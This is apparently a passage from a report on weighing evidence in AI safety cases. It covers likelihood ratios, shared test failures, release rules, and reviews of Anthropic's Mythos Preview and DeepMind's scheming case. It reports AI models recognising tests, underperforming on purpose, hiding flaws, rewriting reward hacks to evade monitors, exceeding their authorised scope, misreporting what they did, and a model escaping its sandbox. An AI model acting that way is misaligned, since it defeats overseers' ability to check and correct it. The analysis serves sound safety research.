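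A structured argument works best for doubts that nobody can quantify. In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby developed, the people writing a safety case record objections to it, called defeaters. They must then answer each one with evidence, change the argument, or openly accept the objection as a remaining doubt. They must also check whether each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite, much as a likelihood ratio does.

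For the coding agent, one objection would be "the agent passed the evaluations and the replays because it recognised them". The reviewers would attach it to both results, so that nobody could close it for one and forget the other. This method needs people who are willing and able to raise serious objections. A long list of closed objections can mislead because it looks thorough even when the most important one is missing. The method also doesn't give the probability that a decision may need.

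A shared cause of error is also easy to miss when the safety argument is split by stage of development. Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals to write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. If a mistake in training led the agent to recognise tests, the team responsible for the training case may not know that the mistake undermines evidence in another safety case.

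Kaur suggests that, with any of these methods, one could find the most that each source could reveal and reject a safety case that claims more confidence than its sources could together support. But Kaur hasn't worked out how to add up these limits for different kinds of evidence, and isn't confident that the idea would work on real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

For the coding agent, the most sensible approach is probably to list the shared causes in a structured argument, put the two or three most important ones into a small network, and report a range, such as 1.5% to 10.6%, along with the assumptions behind each end.

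### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose the agent passes the evaluations and the replays but the interpretability search flags it. A flag has a ratio of 6. Multiplying 0.24, 0.56 and 6 gives about 0.8, which would lower the reviewers' probability that the agent is unsafe from 20% to 17%. The good and bad results seem to have roughly cancelled out.

This is misleading if some unsafe agents recognise tests. If an unsafe agent has a 30% chance of doing so, the ratio for the two clean behavioural results is 0.484. Multiplying by 6 gives 2.9, which makes the probability that the agent is unsafe 42%. An agent that hides its flaw would show both clean behaviour and suspicious internal activity, so the conflict between these results is evidence that the agent is hiding a flaw.

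The reviewers should therefore write down the explanations that fit all the results and look for a test for which they predict different outcomes, rather than average the results. One such test is to suppress the agent's recognition of tests. Its behaviour may get worse if it is hiding something, but should stay mostly the same if the flag is a false alarm. The reviewers should also repeat the search on new inputs and check whether a harmless habit explains the flag, as double negatives did in UK AISI's auditing game.

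If a team examines every flag until it finds an innocent explanation but accepts every clean result at once, it will end up with reassuring evidence about almost any agent. It is fairer to decide in advance how thoroughly to check each kind of result, and to look for faults in some of the clean results too.

Sometimes one result completely refutes another. In the argument that combines a proof with tests, a single failure of a kind the proof ruled out shows that the proof, or one of its assumptions, is wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood say that the argument then rests on the tests alone. The tests might still be enough, since one failure alongside 6,635 successes would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. If the engineers fix the fault, though, the old results don't automatically apply to the new version of the system.

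A failed replay is a harder case. Suppose the coding agent passes the other two checks but deletes a customer's folder in one of the replays, which has a ratio of 5. The combined ratio is 0.24 × 0.44 × 5 = 0.53, so the probability that the agent is unsafe falls from 20% to about 12%. This is plausible because even an acceptable agent fails one of the replays 10% of the time. But the reviewers now also know of a specific fault that they can investigate and fix, and passing the other checks doesn't remove it.

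### Counting the failures that methods share

Reviewers can look for shared causes of error by running all their methods on the same reference models with planted flaws. Besides measuring each method's detection rate, as Kaur recommends, they have to record which models each method missed, so that they can count the models that several methods missed.

Suppose the reviewers build 100 flawed models. The evaluations miss 20 of them, the replays miss 50 and the interpretability search misses 40. If the misses were independent, about 4 models would get past all three, because 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04. The reviewers compare this with what they find (again, the numbers are illustrative):

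| Methods that missed the model | Models expected if the misses are independent | Models found |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and replays | 10 | 18 |
| Evaluations and interpretability | 8 | 16 |
| Replays and interpretability | 20 | 22 |
| All three | 4 | 15 |

Nearly every model that got past the evaluations also got past the replays, so the replays added little protection against the flaws that the evaluations missed. The reviewers should read the records of the 15 models that got past everything and find out what those models have in common. If most of them recognised when they were being tested, the next improvement should be more realistic tests. If the same grader overlooked the same kind of harm in each, a different grader would help more.

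The joint count can also replace the multiplication. Suppose 69 of 100 sound models pass all three checks. The ratio for three clean results is then 0.15 / 0.69 = 0.22, and the probability that the coding agent is unsafe is 5.2%. Treating the misses as independent would have given 1.4%. The joint miss rate of 15% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 24%, which puts the probability that the agent is unsafe between about 3% and 8%, even if the figure for sound models is exact.

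Testing a small set of models can't establish that the methods' errors are independent. If the reviewers tested only ten flawed models and none got past all three methods, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 26%. This is a milder version of the problem Butler and Finelli describe, because the rarer joint failures are, the more models the reviewers must test to show it.

The choice of planted flaws matters as much as their number. If the flaws appear in 1 task in 10, a set of 3,000 tests will catch nearly all of them and there will be no joint misses to count. The flaws should be about as rare, or as dependent on unusual conditions, as the ones the reviewers fear. Some of the models should recognise tests and behave well in them, and some should have been trained against the detectors that the reviewers plan to use. If all the models misbehave openly, the three methods could look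 independent even though a more careful agent would get past them all.

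## From combined evidence to an estimate of risk and a decision

After three clean results, the probability that the coding agent is unsafe is between 1.5% and 10.6%, depending on how far the checks share errors. Whoever decides on the release needs to ask separately how much risk remains if the company releases this agent, and how much risk the checks remove on average across all the agents the company might submit to them.

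The risk from an agent that passes a company's checks depends on how many of the company's agents are unsafe to begin with, as well as on how good the checks are. If nearly all the agents are acceptable, one that passes useless checks is still low-risk. If most are unsafe, checks that stop nine in ten of the unsafe ones can still leave too much risk in those that pass. Anthropic has written that a safety case should ideally support a limit on the probability of catastrophe, which would bound the risk without showing how well the checks work.

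### Evidence that changed a decision

Checking an AI system reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results, for example by fixing the system, adding a safeguard or cancelling the release. If a company would release a model regardless of the results, the tests might help it predict the damage but would not prevent any.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and how it reported its work to users.

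The decision kept that model from customers, but how much risk it removed depends on what they got instead. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The new model's tendency to leave out known obstacles is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, although GPT-6.2 may still be much better in this respect. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often each model does this and what rate counts as acceptable.

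Holding a model back also does not address the risk inside the company. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports Anthropic's comment that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risk. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since an unreleased model did most of the damage.

### How sure to be before releasing

Kaur derives a release rule from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If a needless delay costs 1 unit, the expected cost of releasing is P(unsafe) × L and the expected cost of holding back is P(acceptable) × 1. Releasing is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

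P(unsafe) / P(acceptable) ≤ 1/L

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, so the combined likelihood ratio has to be no more than 1 / (L × prior odds).

To estimate L for the coding agent, the reviewers start from the 90 extra harmful actions a year that an unsafe agent would take compared with an acceptable one. Suppose each action costs a customer $20,000, for a total of $1.8 million, and a needless delay costs the company $90,000. (These figures, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.) Then L is $1.8 million / $90,000 = 20. The posterior odds must be at most 1/20 = 0.05, a probability of about 4.8%. Since the prior odds are 0.25, the combined ratio must be at most 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

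| Assumption about errors | Combined ratio | Odds that the agent is unsafe | Decision when L = 20 | Highest L that allows release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.06 | 0.015 | Release | 67 |
| The two behavioural checks share a cause of error | 0.215 | 0.054 | Hold back | 18.6 |
| All three checks share it | 0.475 | 0.119 | Hold back | 8.4 |

In the middle case the agent narrowly fails. If the reviewers had put the cost of each harmful action at $18,000, L would have been 18 and they would have released the agent. Nobody can estimate such costs to within 10%, so the last column is more useful to a decision-maker than the verdict. It also helps people who disagree about the costs, because each can compare their own L with the figure in that column.

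The company should settle on L before it sees the results. Customers bear most of the harm in this example while the company bears the cost of delay, so the company has a reason to choose a low value. A regulator might choose a much higher one. Kaur's example is a regulator who treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay, starts from even odds, and therefore needs a ratio of 0.01. With L at 100 and the coding agent's prior odds, the ratio would have to be 0.04 or less, and three clean results would not be enough even if their errors were independent.

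Companies usually have more than two options. They can release the agent to a few customers, remove its permission to delete files, or delay while they collect more evidence. Some of these options lower L. If the company could detect an unsafe agent and withdraw it within a month, it would prevent about eleven-twelfths of the extra harm, and L would fall to about 1.7. The prior odds of 0.25 would then be low enough for release even without any checks. Releasing the agent on that basis would be reckless unless the reviewers had good evidence that the monitors would notice the harm, because an agent that hides its flaw from tests may also hide it from monitors.

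### How much risk the checks remove

Suppose the company would otherwise release every agent but releases only those that pass all three checks. Without the checks, there would be an average of 20 harmful actions a year per candidate agent, because 20% of agents are unsafe and each unsafe agent does 100. If the checks' errors are independent, an unsafe agent passes all three with probability 0.206 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.041. The checks therefore stop 96% of unsafe agents and reduce the average to 0.8.

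| | Independent errors | Behavioural checks share a cause | All three share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agents stopped | 96% | 85% | 67% |
| Harmful actions a year by unsafe agents, averaged over all agents submitted | 0.8 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Acceptable agents held back | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Expected harmful actions a year by an agent that passes | 11.3 | 14.6 | 19.6 |

The second row shows how much of the original 20 is left, and so how much risk the checks removed. The last row shows how much risk remains, including the 10 harmful actions a year that even an acceptable agent takes, which better checks of this kind could not remove.

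Holding back 31% of acceptable agents is a major drawback. Since 80% of agents are acceptable, about one submission in four would be delayed needlessly. Developers would investigate the failure, retrain the agent and submit it again. But if they repeat this until it passes, which is the stopping rule that nostalgebraist suspected, the 96% figure no longer applies.

The figures also depend on what the company would have done without the checks. A company that applied Kaur's rule with L at 20 would not have released any of these agents on the prior alone, so unsafe ones would not have harmed its customers. The checks help that company by letting acceptable agents through. Holding back every agent results in an average loss of 0.8 units, since 80% of the delays are needless. Releasing those that pass results in an average loss of 0.41 units if errors are independent, but 0.84 if the behavioural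 checks share a cause of error, which is slightly worse than releasing nothing.

### Where the prior comes from

The prior probability of 20% strongly affects all these results, so the reviewers need to explain how they chose it. A company's own record is a good place to start. This company later judged ten of its earlier versions unsafe. If it has built 50 versions in all, the unsafe share is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%.

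The record probably understates the risk, because a version whose fault nobody found counts as acceptable. It may also be a poor guide to a new version much more capable than the others. The reviewers can adjust for such differences using what they know about this agent. They might start with a higher estimate if training records show that it often earned rewards for shortcuts, or a lower one if it differs only slightly from a well-tested version. Several people should make this judgement separately before they discuss it, so that the first to speak does not influence the rest.

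The reviewers must not count evidence again if they already used it to set the prior. If they chose a prior of 20% partly because the agent did well in early tests, they can't also multiply by the likelihood ratio for those tests.

Even a careful prior will be rough, and the best way to show how much the choice of prior matters is to repeat the calculation with other priors. Each figure below is the probability that the agent is unsafe after three clean results.

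| Prior probability | Independent errors | Behavioural checks share a cause | All three share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 32.2% |
| Highest prior that allows release when L = 20 | 46% | 19% | 9.5% |

A reader who distrusts the 20% prior can compare their own with the limit in the last row to see which decision follows. For any prior from 10% to 34%, the reviewers would release the agent if errors are independent and hold it back if all three checks share a cause. Within that range, the exact prior affects the decision only in the middle case. Finding out whether unsafe agents recognise the tests would therefore probably do more to settle the decision than arguing about whether the prior should be 15% or 25%.

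### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

For some harms, even a small chance in a year is unacceptable. The best-known standard for such harms comes from aviation, where a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 340 years. Butler and Finelli made the same kind of calculation in 1993 and concluded that no practical amount of testing could measure reliability at this level.

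Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone who starts with almost no idea of a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give it only about a 50% chance of running equally long again without failing.

Suppose the coding agent's reviewers also worry about a much worse harm, such as the agent destroying every copy of a customer's data. If they start by treating all possible rates of this harm as equally likely, then after n clean tests, the probability that the next m tasks will be clean is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). With 3,000 clean tests, this is 50% for the next 3,000 tasks but only 3% for the year's 100,000. To be 99% sure of a year without this harm, they would need about 9.9 million clean tests.

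Reviewers may reasonably believe that such a harm is rare, and with this more optimistic prior they would need fewer tests. But if they are almost certain after only 3,000 tests, they must have been almost certain before testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, including good development practice and the record of similar products, could justify such a prior. They thought it could help, but not enough to make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

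AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of an agent at once instead of waiting for real flights. With enough computing power, 9.9 million tests may be possible. Making the tests resemble real work is harder, and running more of them does not reduce the doubt about whether they do. For the worst harms, it makes more sense to remove the agent's ability to cause them, for instance by keeping backups behind a proved access rule that stops the agent from reaching them.

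### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A count of failures leaves out how close an agent came to failing, which can differ greatly between two agents that both pass 3,000 tests. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures among many more queries than a developer can test.

Jones and colleagues estimate an elicitation probability for each test query, the probability that the model will show the unwanted behaviour in response. This probability is extremely low for most queries but much higher for a few, and a larger sample will usually include more dangerous queries. They found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular pattern as the sample grows. They extend this pattern to larger samples with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from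 a few decades of records.

Suppose the most dangerous task in a typical batch of 100 gives the coding agent a 1 in 10^6 chance of doing harm, and the most dangerous in a batch of 1,000 gives it a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the batch grows tenfold. In the form of the pattern that Jones and colleagues use, it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase. It would be about 2.7 for 10,000 tasks and 1.8 for 100,000. If the agent does 100,000 tasks in a year, the most dangerous of them would have about a 1 in 60 chance of doing harm. The reviewers could make this forecast even if they had never seen the agent fail.

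Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. The forecasts were useful for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had used to fit the pattern. This method improves on counting failures, but it makes up for the shortage of data by assuming that the pattern continues. The researchers suggest checking how well the pattern fits and adding margins of error to the forecasts.

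The method also needs the elicitation probabilities, and measuring a chance of 1 in a million by asking the same question repeatedly would take millions of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a faster way, which is to steer a copy of the model towards harmful responses and then correct for the steering. The correction weights each harmful response by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the steered model's probability. If half of the steered model's responses are harmful and their average weight is 0.000002, the estimate for the original model is 0.5 × 0.000002, or 1 in a million.

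A steered copy may fail in quite different ways from the original model's rare failures, and the estimate can then be far too low without any visible warning. Other sampling methods are at an earlier stage. Dorman and colleagues used one in 2026 that needs no steered copy, but their experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

These forecasts still need realistic tests. Jones and colleagues studied what happens as the number of queries grows, but not when the kind of query changes, and they hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. They suggest drawing test queries from earlier use or from a small trial with real users. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the forecast will also be too optimistic. Such forecasts could help the reviewers with harms that occur once in a few million tasks, but they are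 much too uncertain to support a claim about harms that occur once in a billion.

### Reviews at each stage of development

The harm a mistake could cause depends on what a model can access, so evidence that justifies one step in its development may not justify the next. In its 2026 reviews, OpenAI assesses at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The company describes this standard in words rather than as a probability.

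During research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model to behave well, so it depends mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Once employees start to use a model, it can reach more of the internet, as well as Slack and the company's code and internal systems, and OpenAI relies more heavily on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. The evidence has to change too, because a test of whether the sandbox holds is very relevant during research but much less relevant to how a model treats an employee's files.

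In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company now writes an explicit safety case before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by rewards) that it expects to raise capability significantly. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead* quotes the statement and reports his view that the industry's earlier frameworks had concentrated on finished models.

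The training guidelines that OpenAI published later that month do not cover use by employees or customers, but they do include a form of decision rule. According to The Indian Express, they advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold would be very useful for the coding agent, because its estimated risk depends heavily on whether it recognises tests.

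OpenAI has also delayed decisions in order to collect evidence. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. Such a delay is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision.

Who makes the decision also matters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The leaders who can reject a recommendation are also responsible for revenue, so they feel the cost of a delay directly. If they had to write down their L and their prior in advance, the board committee could at least see whether they had changed the standard to fit the result.

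A wrong decision does less harm if developers can stop the model quickly. OpenAI says its Control Room system can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. This would limit the damage only once somebody gave the order, so it would have helped less in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when staff saw warning signs and let the work continue.

### When evidence expires

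A safety case describes a particular system at a particular time, and later changes can make its evidence outdated. In December 2026 OpenAI warned that the evidence supporting confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Besides recognising tests more easily, newer models may evade older monitors. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. A detection rate measured on GPT-6 Astra would therefore be too high for GPT-6.2 Astra.

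Evidence that a model is contained can suddenly become outdated. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of the research environment. This is a sensible way to keep the evidence current, because each new model may find a way out that earlier models missed.

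For the coding agent, the reviewers can list in advance the changes that should reopen the case:

| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Nearly all evidence about behaviour, and detectors trained on the old version's activations | Repeat the evaluations and replays; retrain and retest the detectors |
| A new tool, such as a web browser | Tests in which the agent did not have the tool; proofs about access rules that have changed | Test tasks that use the tool; redo the proofs |
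| Ten times as many customers | The match between test tasks and real work; the estimate of L | Draw new tasks from the new customers' work; recalculate the costs |
| Publication of the test tasks | Any later result on those tasks, since the agent may have trained on them | Write new tasks and variants |

Wider access can raise the risk even if the agent stays the same. With a million tasks a year, an unsafe agent would take 1,000 harmful actions instead of 100. Some of the new customers may also try to make it misbehave, which the original test tasks did not cover.

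The law also gives some developers a timetable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the European Union's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or if connecting the model to new systems increases the risk. Fixed dates help catch gradual changes, but six months is a long time to wait after a new version or a new tool.

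Small updates are the hardest to judge, because repeating every check for each one would be very expensive. Suppose the company makes a minor change to the coding agent, and the reviewers think there is a 75% chance that the old results still apply. If they don't, the probability that the agent is unsafe goes back to 20%. If the behavioural checks share a cause of error, the new probability is 0.75 × 5.1% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.8%. Even if their errors are independent, it is 6.1%, which is above the 4.8% limit for release. The reviewers could rely on the old results only if the errors were independent and the chance that the update had made those results irrelevant were below about 18%.

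## Two published assessments and how they held up

Assessments of real models seldom contain likelihood ratios. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 60-page risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, and in 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The arguments in both are mostly in words, so a reader has to work out how much each piece of evidence contributes.

### Attempting harm and succeeding

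Anthropic asked whether Mythos Preview might misuse its access inside an organisation, mainly Anthropic itself, in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely. The assessment excluded honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. It also excluded harm through customers' use, because only a few customers had the model.

To cause this kind of harm, a model has to attempt it and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic assessed these two halves separately and then applied the results to six routes to harm. An earlier report of this type had nine routes and took six months, with information from hundreds of people, according to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. For each route, Anthropic rated its reasons for reassurance:

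| Route to harm | Reasons to expect no harmful attempt | Reasons to expect an attempt to fail or do limited damage |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | Moderate, weak | Weak, moderate |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Moderate | Moderate, weak |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Moderate | Moderate, moderate |
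| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak, weak |
| Copying itself to an outside server and running there | Moderate | Weak, moderate, weak |
| Running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company | Weak, moderate | Weak, weak |

Eleven of the 21 ratings are moderate, ten are weak and none is strong. Overall, Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

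### Why Anthropic expected no attempt

Anthropic reasoned that if any of its earlier models had consistently pursued a dangerous goal, warning signs would have appeared after release, and it had seen none. Because it had trained Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, it concluded that the new model probably had no such goal either. It gave this argument less weight than in previous reports because the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually large. It also accepted that a model might behave well for months to avoid being caught, but thought it very unlikely that its older models had done this without some visible failure.

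The next evidence came from training. Anthropic searched the training tasks for any that rewarded cheating or seeking power, and used monitors to check the model's work during training. Staff tested a key part of this monitoring on known reward hacks, ways of earning a reward by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and it caught about 90% of them. They then had Mythos Preview rewrite some of the hacks to avoid detection. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the level that counts as a severe issue, but up to ten rounds of rewriting with feedback from the monitor did so for about 40% of them.

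The 90% figure is probably the more relevant one, since Anthropic did not train the model against these monitors. But it is a detection rate for kinds of cheating that staff already knew about. Anthropic had not measured how well the search of the training tasks worked, and it knew that the search had missed some bad tasks.

The alignment audit found one worrying tendency. When a technical obstacle blocked its task, Mythos Preview sometimes ignored instructions and common sense to get past it, and in rare cases earlier versions seemed to cover this up. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the US think tank IST, quotes the company's view that the final model was "greatly improved", though the problem had not disappeared. Anthropic called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and its riskiest.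 It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice by leading them up harder mountains.

Interpretability gave mixed support. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of the behavioural test transcripts, the model's internal activity showed that it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Suppressing its recognition of tests modestly increased some misbehaviour but hardly affected deception. More realistic tests would help only partly. When UK AISI made the surroundings of its tests more realistic, models could no longer reliably tell them from real use, but they could still recognise alignment tests from the nature of the task.

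Anthropic therefore relied most heavily on records of real work by its own staff, where the model had no test to recognise. This is probably the best evidence in the report, but staff ask for a narrower and less hostile range of things than auditors do. Collecting it is also risky, because the model already has real access while the evidence accumulates. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let Mythos Preview work more widely inside the company, but admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first gave employees access.

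### Three explanations for finding nothing

Apart from this recklessness, Anthropic found no tendency that would significantly raise the risk. It considered three explanations: there was no such tendency, the model had hidden one, or the assessment had failed to bring one out. It concluded with moderate confidence that there was none.

The assessors would find nothing under any of the three explanations, so the clean result alone cannot show which is right. Choosing between them requires the prior and separate evidence about the model's ability to hide and the range of situations covered.

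Anthropic cited tests of covert ability as evidence against the second explanation. The tests suggested that Mythos Preview could not reliably keep a dangerous aim secret, although it was somewhat better at this than earlier models. This evidence is useful but partly circular, because a model with something to hide would also have a reason to do badly on the tests. Anthropic thought it unlikely that Mythos Preview had done badly on purpose, but said it could not rule this out.

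In a post, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, disputes the claim that the assessment would probably have detected a consistently misaligned model. It also argues that current assessments are not critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If that is right, Anthropic's verdict could be correct even though its assessment contributed little to it.

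Anthropic argued against the third explanation, saying that its employees' work had probably given the model opportunities for all six kinds of harm. But its audit had missed the reference model that sabotaged code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic replied that such a flaw would do no harm unless staff used the model that way, and that its monitoring did detect the sabotage. This answer is reasonable for the uses that existed in April, but would stop being so as soon as somebody introduced a new tool with a shared memory.

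The earlier exercises, which Anthropic counts as successes, are also weaker evidence than they appear. In one, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 unusual behaviours, and one of the three it missed was quietly doing poor work on safety research, the first route in the table. In another, a quick manual review found alarming deception in all four misaligned models, but also milder problems in all four comparison models. Only one of the exercises used a planted flaw that Anthropic had extensively optimised to be hard to find.

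thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, concludes from the failed exercise that fairly simple strategies would get a misaligned model through every test, if it happened to learn them in training without being noticed. He was nevertheless confident that Anthropic was right about this particular model. These views are compatible, because a good reason to trust a model need not be a good reason to trust the tests.

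### Whether an attempt would have failed

The other half of the argument depends largely on monitoring. Claude models reviewed records of Anthropic's internal use afterwards, and staff examined about 50 of the most suspicious ones each week. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat this system. The best strategy got past the monitors nearly every time, but the monitors flagged 14 of 15 attacks written by a model. Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to do no better, because it did not know the system's weaknesses and could not practise against it. Anthropic acknowledged that it was relying significantly on secrecy.

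Monitoring after the event cannot prevent a first attack, but it can expose a model that attacks repeatedly. Anthropic argued that a model that attacked once would probably do so again. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks on each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is highest when p = 1/n. For large n, that maximum is about 37%, so the model attacks either never or more than once at least about 63% of the time.

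That calculation doesn't support the claim. The 63% consists of a 37% chance of no attack and a 26% chance of two or more. Among models that attack at all, about 58% do so exactly once. If attacks are rarer, the share is higher. Among models expected to attack 0.1 times, about 95% of those that attack at all would do so only once. Anthropic's claim may still be right, since a model with a lasting goal might keep trying, but the claim would need a different argument.

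Combining the two halves can also understate the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of an attempt and that 10% of attempts would succeed. The risk is then 1%. But only models that have passed the audit can make an attempt, and they are likely to be better than average at evading monitors. If half of their attempts would succeed, the risk is 5%. This selection can be strong. In the invented coding agent example, when all three checks share a cause of error, 91% of the unsafe agents that pass are the kind that recognises tests.

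Anthropic gave no probability for "very low" and no rule for deriving it from the ratings. For all six routes, the reasons to expect no attempt also rest mostly on the same alignment assessment, so an error in that assessment would affect every rating. The strongest support for the verdict may be that people still reviewed the model's important work, so a single act of sabotage would have been unlikely to mislead a whole project.

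Anthropic disclosed its mistakes, including a technical error that had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make monitoring that reasoning less reliable. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so the comparison with earlier models could not reveal its effect. Anthropic did not think its mistakes posed a significant risk at this model's level of ability, but said the same rigour would be inadequate for more capable models.

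Outsiders could not check all of this because the public version omits some passages. For the previous report, on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five such passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

### DeepMind's case that its model could not scheme

The people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case had much less access. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months, using Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft.

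DeepMind's case, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's. It has two premises:

- to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as who is watching it;
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, even if it is misaligned. DeepMind therefore didn't have to show what goals the model had, which was the hardest part of Anthropic's task. The review praises the clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests.

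Its first objections are about scope. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the review team had to choose its own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also did not describe the tools, memory and safeguards that the model would have. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain Search, Android and Chrome. It was also unclear whether the case had supported a real decision or was only research.

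The review then cites two accidents as evidence against the first premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide it.

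DeepMind assumed, with little support, that human oversight reliably prevents severe harm, and these examples are good evidence against that assumption. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because nobody was trying to cause damage and a saboteur might have aroused more suspicion. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the review team's threshold of $1 billion. But the CrowdStrike accident is still directly relevant, because the main claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm at all.

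The most serious objection concerns the second premise, which rests entirely on how the model behaved in tests. A poor score shows only that the model did not display an ability on those tasks. DeepMind needed to show that the model lacked the ability, even when deployed with better tools and more accumulated information. The model might also have underperformed on purpose. The review rates the results as moderate support for the narrower conclusion and only weak support for the one DeepMind needed. Barrett and Bloomfield's team argues that behavioural tests of a system whose workings nobody can inspect are never enough for a decision this critical.

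This objection seems right for severe harms. But the team goes too far when it counts as a gap the lack of proof that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, since nobody knows how to provide such proof. Training the model on a few correct solutions, as UK AISI's auditors did, or examining its internal activity could at least have made deliberate underperformance less likely.

Other objections concern how the model is supervised and developed. DeepMind compared overseeing AI systems to overseeing employees, but copies of a model work faster than people, may all make the same mistake and can produce more than anyone has time to read. Their supervisors can also grow tired of alerts or trust the system too much. Like Feakins and colleagues, the review argues that tests of a finished product are not enough without evidence about how the developer works. DeepMind listed several doubts about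 its own case, but did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

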